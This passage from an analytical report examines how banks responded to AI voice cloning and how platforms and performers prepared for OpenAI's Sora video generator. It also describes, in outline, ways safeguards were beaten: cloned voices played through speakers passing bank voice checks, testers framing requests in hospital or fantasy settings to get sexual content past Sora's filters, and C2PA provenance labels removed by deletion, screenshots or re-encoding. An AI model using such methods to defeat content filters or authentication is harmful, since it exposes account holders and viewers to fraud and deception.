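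On each later call, the software measures the caller's speech in the same way and computes a score *s* for how closely it matches the voiceprint. The caller passes if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. The bank can't insist on a perfect match, because colds, bad lines and new handsets change how the same person sounds. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the American government's standards agency, describes the two kinds of error that result:

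False match rate: FMR(*t*) = P(*s* ≥ *t* | someone else is calling)

False non-match rate: FNMR(*t*) = P(*s* < *t* | the customer is calling)

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more customers. For the kinds of biometric check it permits, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%.

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 applies only to the "zero-effort" impostors used in testing, who make no attempt to resemble the customer. It doesn't measure how often a clone would pass, because a clone is made to resemble the customer. A clone that reproduced every feature the software measures would have the same spread of scores as the customer, so it would pass with probability 1 − FNMR(*t*), or more than 95% of the time at NIST's recommended setting. Real clones are imperfect and will pass less often. But the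 bank can't solve the problem by raising the threshold, because a threshold high enough to stop a near-perfect clone would stop the customer almost as often.

Fidelity, the American investment firm, tells customers that their voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere" because the firm stores an encrypted pattern, not a recording. That may well be true of the stored pattern, but a fraudster with a voice clone only needs speech that matches it. NIST notes that biometrics in general are not secrets and that other people can often find them online. Customers who have posted hours of video can't easily change their voice as they would a lost password.

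So the bank also needs to check whether a live person is producing the speech, which the industry calls liveness detection. The software looks for traces of synthesis or signs that somebody is playing a recording into the telephone. Its success depends on keeping up with new voice generators, and very little on the distinctiveness of the customer's voice, which voiceprints were supposed to exploit.

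### Banks had heard the warning before

In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother got past HSBC's voice check by imitating him, without AI. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a writer for Vice, got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI clone of his voice. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how he uploaded five minutes of speech to a free ElevenLabs service. He had to make some adjustments, such as having the clone read a longer passage so that the rhythm sounded natural, before he could get his balance and recent transactions. In March The Guardian reported that AI could fool the voice checks of Australia's tax office and its welfare agency, and in April a Wall Street Journal reporter used ElevenLabs to fool her bank's credit card line.

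In IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023), two security specialists advised organisations to treat voice authentication as obsolete, a year before OpenAI reached the same conclusion. One of them, Lisa O'Connor of the consultancy Accenture, accepted that a voice could still serve as one factor among several, but thought companies should phase it out. She also questioned whether an arms race between cloning and detection was a good use of security budgets.

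On 4 May 2023 Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to JP Morgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank about their voice authentication systems. In his letter to TD Bank (Senate Banking Committee, 2023), he cited the journalists' tests and asked what a caller can reach after passing the voice check, how often the bank reviews the tool, and what it was doing about the threat from AI. He gave the bank two weeks to answer in writing. Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* noted that Brown had not mentioned liveness detection, the technology meant for this problem.

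The answers did not satisfy Brown. In July, he and three other senators complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that regulates consumer financial products, that the banks had no "uniform and robust approach" to AI-driven threats. Their letter, reproduced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*, asked the bureau to review the risks of voice cloning and act under its existing powers.

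OpenAI's advice came too late for banks to act on it before a comparable product existed. The date of the first such product, *c*, can't be later than February 2023, when a free tool beat the voice check at Lloyds. If OpenAI could have released Voice Engine in March 2024, holding it back gained the banks *c* − *c* = 0 months. Even if it could have released the model when it was built in late 2022, the delay gained them a few months at most, and those months had passed before OpenAI's public warning.

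Cox gave ElevenLabs's service five minutes of speech, while Voice Engine needed only 15 seconds. A shorter sample puts more people at risk, including those who have little of their speech online, but the voice check had already failed for anyone who had given a long interview. Banks didn't need access to Voice Engine to find this out, since reporters could test a bank with a free account and a telephone.

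### After March 2024

On 20 May 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, asked American financial regulators in *To Do* (2024) to ban banks from relying on voice authentication alone. This demand is weaker than OpenAI's because a bank could meet it by keeping the voiceprint and adding a second check.

In the same month, however, Bank of Ireland announced an upgrade of its telephone and customer-record systems that would cost more than €34 million and include voice authentication. The bank was taking more than 11,000 calls a day and expected voiceprints to shorten waiting times and improve protection against fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. A project of that size must have been in preparation well before OpenAI's post, and voiceprints were only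 part of it. Still, the announcement shows that a warning may have little effect on a purchase a bank has already planned.

That autumn, the BBC journalist Shari Vahl tested two British banks with a clone of her own voice, which an expert had made from a radio interview (*Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*). She called Santander and Halifax and played the clone saying "my voice is my password", and both automated systems let her in. She first used studio loudspeakers in the office, but the clone also worked when she played it on an ordinary iPad at her kitchen table. *Voice Cloning Tech Is Breaking Customer Authentication Systems* (Devlin, 2024) covered the result on 29 November, eight months after OpenAI's warning.

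Vahl called from her registered number, so a thief would have needed her unlocked phone. She stopped once she had reached the stage where callers can hear account information, and did not try to move money. The test shows that a cloned voice passed the voice check at both banks, but not that it would have passed the rest of their security. Account information alone can still help a criminal. Vahl had recently interviewed a woman who believed a criminal who claimed to be calling from her bank, because he knew about her transactions.

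In March and April 2025, American Banker surveyed 125 executives at American banks, credit unions and payment companies, and reported the results in *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. A third said their institutions had adjusted their processes after experiencing deepfake attacks, 47% were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. Among national banks, 47% had made changes.

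The survey covered deepfakes of every kind, including faked video and the impersonation of colleagues. A bank that had trained its staff to question odd payment requests could say it had adjusted, even if its call centre still accepted voiceprints. The figures therefore show that bankers were responding to AI fraud, but not how many were phasing out voice authentication, as OpenAI had asked.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought too few institutions had stopped when he spoke to regulators and bankers at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025. *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him calling it "crazy" that some would still move a lot of money based on a voiceprint, a check that AI had "fully defeated". Altman also conceded that OpenAI's restraint did not keep the technology from existing, and predicted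 that some bad actor would release it because it wasn't very hard to build. By then, ordinary companies had been selling it for more than two years.

Amazon withdrew its voiceprint feature but directed customers to another supplier of voice authentication, so this was not the phase-out that OpenAI wanted. The feature, Amazon Connect Voice ID, was part of the call-centre software that Amazon rents to other companies. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for it in May 2025 and ended support a year later. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* explains that customers moving to Pindrop could take their callers' enrolled data along. Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant, blamed Amazon's exit on too little investment and expertise. Business was growing for other suppliers. Pindrop had just passed $100 million in revenue, and a Massachusetts credit union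 with nearly 200,000 members was about to adopt voice authentication from a third company.

Wells Fargo was one of the six firms that Brown wrote to. After OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, wrote that the bank had told customers it was disabling voiceprints. But in November 2026 the bank was still inviting customers to enrol on its *Voice Verification* page, so either KnowBe4 was mistaken or the bank changed its mind. The bank does seem to have tightened the service's terms. According to an older page, *Voice Verification FAQs*, customers could speak a passphrase "instead of entering other information", whereas by 2026 the voiceprint worked "in combination with other identifiable information". The older page has no date, so the bank may have made this change before the preview.

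Halifax, Schwab, Fidelity and the pension provider TIAA also continued to accept a voice as proof of identity. The evidence for Halifax is a ruling by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British banks and their customers. The evidence for TIAA is a 2026 trade report, PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey*. Schwab and Fidelity each described their own systems.

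| Firm | Still in use | How the firm used or described it |
|---|---|---|
| Halifax | November 2025 | Available to customers who met its criteria, with other checks for the rest |
| Schwab | June 2026 | Combined with software to recognise synthetic speech |
| Fidelity | July 2026 | "A very strong level of security", with other checks if the voice didn't match |
| TIAA | 2026 | For callers who want to check a balance, transfer funds or speak to a representative, with staff watching for unusual calls |
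| Wells Fargo | November 2026 | Combined with other identifying information |

PLANADVISER also named Transamerica and Empower among the retirement firms using voice-based tools, and reported that more of the industry had been adopting them. These examples can't show what share of banks use voiceprints. They also probably leave out banks that stopped using voiceprints, because firms have more reason to advertise a security feature than to announce its removal.

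### The case for keeping the voiceprint

Bankers' main defence is that voice is only one of several checks. Adam Gill, a product director at Stearns Bank, told American Banker that institutions should keep combining something the customer knows, something the customer has and something the customer is, rather than abandon biometrics altogether. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, said the industry had long known that people could fool voice checks, but recommended pairing them with a PIN or security question, detection software, and signals such as how a customer types or swipes.

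Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026) makes the most confident case for voice authentication. Schwab's Voice ID checks the carrier, device and network as well as the voice, and monitors background noise to tell a live room from a synthetic recording. The company's director of voice products said that even if a false caller sounds like the customer, "the technology knows it's not". Schwab gave no error rates to support this.

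Each added check lowers a fraudster's chance of getting through, unless the fraudster is already certain to pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cloned voice passes the voice comparison 95% of the time, the detector misses one clone in ten, and one fraudster in fifty can make a call appear to come from the customer's phone. If the three are independent, a fraudster gets through with probability 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0019, or about one attempt in 500. But a thief who has snatched an unlocked phone, as in Vahl's example, has already passed the third check and may find recordings of the owner's voice on the phone. The probability is then 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, or nearly one in ten.

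Much therefore depends on the detector, and there is little public evidence about how well detectors work. Biometric Update reported that software from Veridas blocked every attack in a laboratory test, but the test used level 1 attacks under a fixed standard, and criminals can switch to newer generators. Whatever detection Santander and Halifax were using in late 2024 did not catch a cloned voice played from an iPad.

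False alarms cause fewer problems for banks than for the websites that hoped to detect GPT-2's writing. If Bank of Ireland's software checked all 11,000 daily calls and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine callers, staff would have to ask about 110 people a day an extra question. A website that wrongly flags a post has to decide whether to delete it. A bank can therefore set its detector to flag more calls, though each extra question uses up some of the time that voiceprints were supposed to save.

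Santander and Halifax also told Vahl that voice checks are more secure than "knowledge-based" ones, such as asking for a security number or a personal detail. This is plausible, because a criminal with a stolen list of personal details can target many customers at once, while cloning their voices requires a recording of each person. If OpenAI's advice led a bank to return to asking for a mother's maiden name, its customers might be less safe. But banks have options other than security questions. NIST, for example, allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the person holds.

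Santander added that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Its other checks may have been working, or criminals may have found it easier to deceive people than software. The bank also may not always have been able to detect fraud, since a cloned voice that passes the check is recorded as a genuine customer until somebody disputes a payment, and a criminal who only wanted to hear recent transactions may leave nothing to dispute. Deloitte projects that American losses to fraud using generative AI will grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, but that covers every method, so it doesn't show how much involves voice ID. Without losses they can trace to voiceprints, banks have had little commercial reason to give up a system that customers like and that shortens calls.

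### Who could have made them change?

NIST reached the same conclusion as OpenAI in July 2025, the month of Altman's speech. Its guidelines forbid organisations to use voice comparison. They permit faces, fingerprints and irises under certain conditions. For example, if the comparison takes place centrally, the organisation must first authenticate the sensor or the device containing it. The telephone is poorly suited to biometrics because a bank has no such control over an ordinary call, where the caller can play any audio into the microphone.

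However, the guidelines are written for government systems, so private banks don't have to follow them. The guidelines also show no sign that OpenAI's warning played a part. Their stated reasons for limiting biometrics are general, such as that matches are always uncertain and that other people can easily obtain a person's features.

At the Federal Reserve conference, Altman was speaking to people with authority over banks, including his on-stage interviewer, Michelle Bowman, the Fed governor in charge of supervision. She expressed interest, replying that this might be something the Fed and the industry "can think about partnering on". This was more than two years after the senators had asked the consumer bureau to act.

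In 2026, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service sided with Halifax against a customer who had complained that the bank refused to enrol him in voice recognition. The ombudsman wrote that the design of the bank's security was "primarily a matter for its commercial judgment". He was ruling on one complaint, not on the safety of voiceprints, and he doesn't set the rules that banks must follow. But his answer fits what has happened in practice. Each firm weighs shorter calls against a risk it can't easily measure, and decides for itself whether a warning from an AI company changes that calculation.

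### When the clone fools a person instead

The largest loss involving a cloned voice at a bank in 2026 came from deceiving an executive, not a voiceprint system. In February, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the instruction. The fraudsters had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Molesini told his finance department to make a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million left the bank.

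Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that the fraudsters also sent e-mails. No machine ever compared a voice with a stored pattern. The cloned voice had to convince one man, whom the same criminals had led to expect a confirmation. The fraud would have gone ahead in the same way even if every bank in Europe had switched off its voiceprint system the day after OpenAI's warning.

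OpenAI's advice to educate the public about what AI can fake was more relevant, but it evidently hadn't protected the chairman of a bank nearly two years later. He wasn't the only prominent Italian to be deceived. In 2025 fraudsters imitating a government minister persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send almost €1 million abroad. He later got the money back.

Schwab's fraud staff believe the deception usually fails when the victim knows the person supposedly speaking. The Fideuram fraudsters seem to have avoided this problem by impersonating Messina, whom Molesini must have known well, in writing and using the cloned voice for the lawyer. Schwab's more practical advice is to hang up and call back on a number you already have or can find published. A call to Messina's office would probably have stopped the fraud, however good the clone was.

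The bank's ordinary monitoring limited the damage. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. China, Portugal and Italy cooperated to recover roughly €53 million. About €36 million is still missing, after passing through a chain of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrencies. Reuters' sources gave round figures, which fall some €6 million short of the total. Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of response remedy, because it worked after the deception had succeeded, and it would have worked equally well against a forged letter.

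## Were platforms and performers ready when Sora opened to the public?

A bank can decide alone to stop identifying customers by voice, but preparing for realistic AI video involves more people. Fake clips usually reach viewers through platforms such as TikTok or YouTube, and they may use an actor's face or a studio's character. OpenAI demonstrated its video generator, Sora, on 15 February 2024. That gave platforms and performers almost ten months to prepare before the public could use it, and more than nineteen months before OpenAI released the much more realistic Sora 2.

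Platforms spent much of that time promising to label AI video, but most still didn't label it when Sora 2 arrived. Living performers had some protection from launch day. Studios got the rule they wanted about a week later, after users had already filled the app with the studios' characters.

### From demonstration to shutdown

The release and closure dates below come from OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), *Sora 2 is here* (2025) and *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

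| Date | Event | Who could use Sora |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | OpenAI shows videos up to a minute long | Safety testers and selected artists, designers and film-makers |
| 26 November 2024 | Some of the artists leak their access | Anyone, for about three hours |
| 9 December 2024 | OpenAI releases a faster version, Sora Turbo | Paying adult ChatGPT users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
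| 30 September 2025 | OpenAI releases Sora 2 with a social media app | Invited users, at first in the United States and Canada |
| 26 April 2026 | OpenAI closes the website and app | Developers, through the API |
| 24 September 2026 | OpenAI's scheduled end date for the API | Nobody |

The December 2024 version made clips of up to 20 seconds and, as OpenAI admitted, often got the physics wrong. OpenAI let only a small group of testers upload pictures or footage of people, and watched how they used the feature. Everyone else could still generate invented people from written descriptions.

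Sora 2 added sound and made fewer physical mistakes. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball now bounced off the backboard, whereas older models might have moved it straight into the hoop. After recording themselves once in the app, users could put themselves into any scene and decide who else could use their likeness. OpenAI called this feature "cameo" and later "characters". OpenAI had opened the app to its whole staff only the week before the launch.

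OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026 in a brief social media message, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). The company gave no reason at first. The Verge, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, blamed the cost, because Sora used a lot of computing power without earning enough to justify it. People in the industry also said it had fallen behind competing models. By that account, the fakes people made with Sora were not the reason OpenAI withdrew it.

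### What the restricted period was for

In February 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Creating video from text* that it wanted feedback on Sora from outsiders and hoped to give the public "a sense of what AI capabilities are on the horizon". Artists would help make the model more useful to them, and safety testers would look for ways to misuse it. OpenAI would also build a detector for Sora's videos, and it planned to attach C2PA provenance labels if it turned the model into a product. It promised to talk to policymakers, educators and artists about their concerns.

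Most of this was OpenAI preparing its own product. In the post, OpenAI didn't ask platforms to finish their labelling systems, and it gave actors no advice. Six weeks later, by contrast, it told banks which security check to abandon.

By December, OpenAI was describing the release itself as a way to prepare. It said that releasing the technology now would "give society time" to try it and help develop rules and protections for its use. OpenAI kept the limits on real people, so society would be practising with a weaker version, much as readers were supposed to practise with the smaller GPT-2 models.

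### Ten months with the testers

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety report published with the first release, describes two groups of outsiders who used the model early. More than 300 artists and other creative workers from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. From September, safety testers in nine countries examined over 15,000 of Sora's outputs, after tests of a version without safeguards.

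Safety testers found that they could get sexual content past Sora's filters by setting a request in a hospital or a fantasy world, which worked until OpenAI added further protection. They could also use the most troubling clip Sora would make as the starting point for something worse. OpenAI used their results to adjust its filters and strengthen its checks on uploaded pictures of people. This made Sora harder to misuse but did nothing about clips from other generators.

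The artists' feedback also weakened labelling. They told OpenAI that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so the company let paying users download videos without it. Those files still carried an invisible provenance label, but it helps viewers only if a platform reads it.

Some of the artists thought OpenAI was using them for publicity. On 26 November 2024 they posted their access to Sora on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with an open letter to OpenAI. According to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, they complained that OpenAI controlled which videos they could share and was engaged in "art washing". TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports that they also objected to the lack of pay. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that it offered free access and grants.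 It closed the leak after about three hours. Nobody had obtained the model itself, so the leak gave no one lasting access to Sora.

OpenAI also left out people with relevant experience. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had been running a rapid response service for suspected deepfakes for about eighteen months. In *OpenAI's Sora Is Here*, its director, Gregory (2024), wrote that OpenAI had not invited it to test the model, although it had warned the company that fake videos could deceive viewers by imitating shaky, handheld footage, which people tend to trust. Such a clip can mislead people without containing anything a filter would forbid, and Gregory thought the testing had concentrated on forbidden content. He also noted that Sora could extend an existing image forward in time, adding invented events to a real scene. Three days after the release, he still thought there was time to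 prepare.

At least one person in the film industry acted on the demonstration straight away. Tyler Perry, the American film-maker, paused an $800 million expansion of his studio after seeing what Sora could do, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*. But Perry was protecting an investment, and his decision did not help the people who might have worked at the larger studio.

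### What the platforms promised

Platforms have three main ways to tell whether a video is synthetic. They can require the uploader to disclose it, read a signal that the generator put in the file, or run a detector on the video.

Platforms started with disclosure rules. YouTube announced in November 2023 that creators would have to disclose realistic synthetic content, and gave them a tool for doing so in March 2024. TikTok requires a label on realistic-looking AI scenes and people, but *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that it also accepts a caption, a sticker or a hashtag. These rules work well for honest users, but a person who wants viewers to believe a fake has no reason to follow them.

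In 2024 several companies promised to rely more on signals in the file. Meta announced its plans on 6 February, nine days before the Sora demonstration. LinkedIn made a similar statement in May and Google did so in September. The publication Indicator later collected these statements. TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use C2PA labels to identify AI video. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) notes that Meta made this promise for images but not for video.

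In early 2024, the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 popular Facebook pages with a lot of AI-generated content and found no labels applied by the platform. Sora may have added some urgency to the work that followed, but the main promises either came before it or continued earlier plans. OpenAI, Google and other AI companies had already told the Biden administration that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated.

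The 2024 election accord has an equally weak connection to Sora. Twenty technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February, the day after the demonstration. They couldn't have negotiated it in a day, so the demonstration didn't cause it. The companies promised to develop tools to trace and detect deceptive AI content about elections, to respond to it on their services, and to explain their policies to the public. The accord covered faked candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. It was voluntary and set no deadlines for building the tools.

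Sora didn't test the accord either, because OpenAI released it almost five weeks after the American presidential election. Keeping Sora out of that campaign may have been the clearest benefit of the delay. But the benefit was limited, since VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* notes that many competing video generators were available by the time Sora came out.

The third method, detection, remained the least developed. Pinterest said it had built programs that recognise AI images without any marker. But *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels, found no clear evidence that social media platforms were using such detectors. According to *Signals of Provenance* (2025), Meta acknowledged that it couldn't detect AI-generated video or audio without embedded signals, especially when the content came from other companies' tools.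 *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found that nine platforms described looking for signals in files. Few did more than add a label when a user broke the disclosure rules.

### How a provenance label gets lost

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group that oversees the standard. Its labels are also called Content Credentials. A generator attaches a label in four main steps.

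1. It writes a record of how it made the file. The record in a Sora clip that The Washington Post examined included "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".
2. It computes a fingerprint of the video, called a hash, and adds it to the record. Changing the video would produce a different hash.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that belongs to the company.
4. It stores the signed record inside the video file.

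Anyone with suitable software can then check the signature and compute the hash again. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the record is genuine and the video hasn't changed since the generator signed it. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries its history.

Technology companies call these labels tamperproof, which is true only in a narrow sense. Changing the record to say that a camera filmed the video breaks the signature, but a forger can delete the record and the video will still play. The missing label won't look suspicious, because most ordinary videos have no C2PA label.

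Labels can disappear before a video leaves the generator's website. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button preserved the label, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it. In the forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, another user reports finding the label only on videos downloaded without the visible watermark. The two testers may have used different versions or subscriptions. The Washington Post reports that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a watermark nor a C2PA label.

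Taking a screenshot also drops the label, because it creates a new file containing only what was on the screen. Uploading a video can remove the label too. Platforms usually convert the video into new files of several sizes, and these won't have the label unless the platform copies it over or writes a new one.

Even when the label arrives intact, the platform has to be able to read it. *AI disclosure on social media*, by IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, explains some of the failures in early 2026. OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA, and Meta put a simpler, unsigned tag in its files. Instagram seemed to read the simpler tag and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. IPTC recommended that generators include both kinds of label.

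Finally, someone has to show the result to viewers. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes kept it for internal use. Companies have reason to be careful about displaying it. Photoshop adds C2PA data automatically, and when Meta began labelling images in 2024, photographers complained that it was marking their edited photographs as AI creations. The Verge reported that Meta changed the wording to "AI Info". The new label avoided some false accusations but gave viewers less information.

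Invisible watermarks in the picture could survive some of these losses. OpenAI put them in Sora's videos, and Google had a similar system called SynthID. But in October 2025 neither company offered its video detector to the public, so an outsider who received a suspicious clip couldn't check it for a watermark.

### What the audits found

The clearest test of readiness came in October 2025, just after Sora 2's release, when The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a C2PA label, and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the label. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open. One video can't establish a platform's average performance, but a working system should have caught this one because it came straight from a well-known generator with its label in place.

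Indicator ran a larger test in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55%. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling would improve.

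*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published by Indicator in March 2026, tested whether platforms labelled more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube now recognised everything from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn missed Meta's content and Pinterest missed Google's, so each scored about two-thirds.

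By then OpenAI was about to close Sora. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough audit, came after the closure and examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers uploaded content from ten popular generators and collected 10,722 public posts using keywords related to AI and to risks such as threats to elections or public health. Experts then examined 500 of the posts by hand.

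| Audit | Material | What platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora clip on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, and 15 of 105 on Instagram |
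| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Uploads with standard signals on four platforms | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Deepfakes that experts found among public posts | 33% |

The last two figures measure different things. In the upload test, every file had a signal for the platform to read. Other people had already handled the deepfakes, and some of the makers probably wanted to hide where the videos came from. Viewers most need help with videos like these, which had a median of 160,000 views. Because the sample was selected by keyword, it doesn't represent everything on the platforms, but it focuses on posts where a fake could do harm.

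Labelling only some deepfakes can encourage viewers to take a missing label as proof that a video is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 videos in a feed are deepfakes, and the platform labels 33 of them and no real videos. Of the 967 videos without a label, 67 are deepfakes, so a missing label lowers the chance that a video is a deepfake only from 10% to about 7%. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels informed viewers but could also make them more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

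Most of the measured improvement in labelling came after Sora 2's public release. In August 2025, the month before that release, the research group AI Forensics studied automated accounts posting AI content on TikTok. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed another 12% in captions, while TikTok had labelled 1%. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all four platforms they studied applied labels automatically. Embarrassing audits and legal deadlines in Europe and California may have contributed to the change. The timing gives little support to the idea that the 2024 release delay was responsible.

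The late start left viewers exposed to unlabelled fakes. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video of the White House in which a voice like Donald Trump's berated his cabinet. It had no AI label and drew more than 3 million views within days. Nabiha Syed told the newspaper, "They should have been prepared", when commenting on the platforms' reliance on creators to disclose their fakes.

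### Actors and the dead

OpenAI prepared some protection for performers before releasing Sora. In December 2024 its software rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures, and also rewrote prompts that asked for the style of a living artist. OpenAI limited uploads of pictures of real people to a small pilot because of the potential for abuse, even though artists had told the company the feature was valuable.

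Sora 2 made consent the general rule for likenesses. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the model would block videos of real people unless they had agreed through the cameo feature, and would refuse to generate public figures from a written prompt. In testing, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of attempts to make sexual content with a person's likeness, a rate that would let through 16 of every 1,000 attempts.

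The rule on public figures had a large gap. A writer for Indicator who tried the app in its first days couldn't make videos of Trump or Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, but could easily make them of Martin Luther King Jr., John F. Kennedy and the children's television presenter Fred Rogers. All three were dead, so they couldn't record a cameo or refuse consent.

OpenAI restricted videos of King, Rogers and Michael Jackson only after families and an actors' union protested, according to Fortune (2025). Sora's filters also failed to block the likenesses of some living performers. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found Sora videos that used his face and voice without his consent. In a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

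The preparation therefore worked reasonably well for the case OpenAI had planned for, a living celebrity whose name appears in a prompt, but less well for private people in videos made with other tools. Gregory had pointed out in 2024 that deepfakes also target people too obscure for a developer to put on a list of protected names. A famous actor has a union and an agent who can get a company's attention within days, while someone whose former partner fakes a video of them can usually only report it with a button.

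### Whose characters?

At first, OpenAI let Sora 2 generate copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned that OpenAI was "opening themselves up to lawsuits", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025). Talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. The opt-out gave owners a way to protect their characters, but it left the work to them, even when a studio had thousands of characters.

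Users soon made videos that the rule permitted, including SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and OpenAI's Sam Altman grilling Pikachus, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that owners would get more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He also hoped to share some revenue with owners who agreed to take part. The original approach lasted one week, according to Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore*. By the eighth day, users were complaining to each other that Sora rejected almost everything they tried.

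Altman said that a company can learn only so much in advance. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issues at length before the launch, but "now that we have a product out we can do more than just ...". Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?* quotes a later remark from The Verge, in which Altman said that people had responded differently once they saw the product, and that video felt more different from images than they had expected.

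This is convincing for some of what OpenAI learned. Altman reported that people were making far more videos each than expected, often for very small audiences, which a few hundred selected artists could not have shown. It may also be hard to predict how people will react to seeing themselves in a stranger's joke, especially from a week of testing on a company's own staff.

It is much less convincing for copyright. In February 2024, OpenAI said that once Sora was in a product, its filters would reject requests for celebrity likenesses or "the IP [intellectual property] of others". Nineteen months later, it launched Sora 2 with a looser rule. There were other warnings in between. The Washington Post (2025) reported tests suggesting that OpenAI had built an earlier version of its video technology using films and Netflix shows. In September 2025, Disney sent a legal demand to the chatbot company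 Character.AI over users' imitations of Disney characters.

Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Fortune reported that in November 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed it out ahead of competitors. The opt-out rule also gave the new app familiar characters to attract users from the first day. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish from outside, but longer testing wouldn't have helped much if the company already knew about the objection and chose to proceed.

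OpenAI could change the rule quickly once it decided to, because it controlled the filter. Labels are slower to fix, since the generator and every platform that receives the file have to support the same signals. How quickly OpenAI acted also depended on who was complaining. Disney later made a $1 billion deal with OpenAI, but few of the people in Sora's videos could have negotiated anything similar. OpenAI wound down the Disney deal when it closed Sora.

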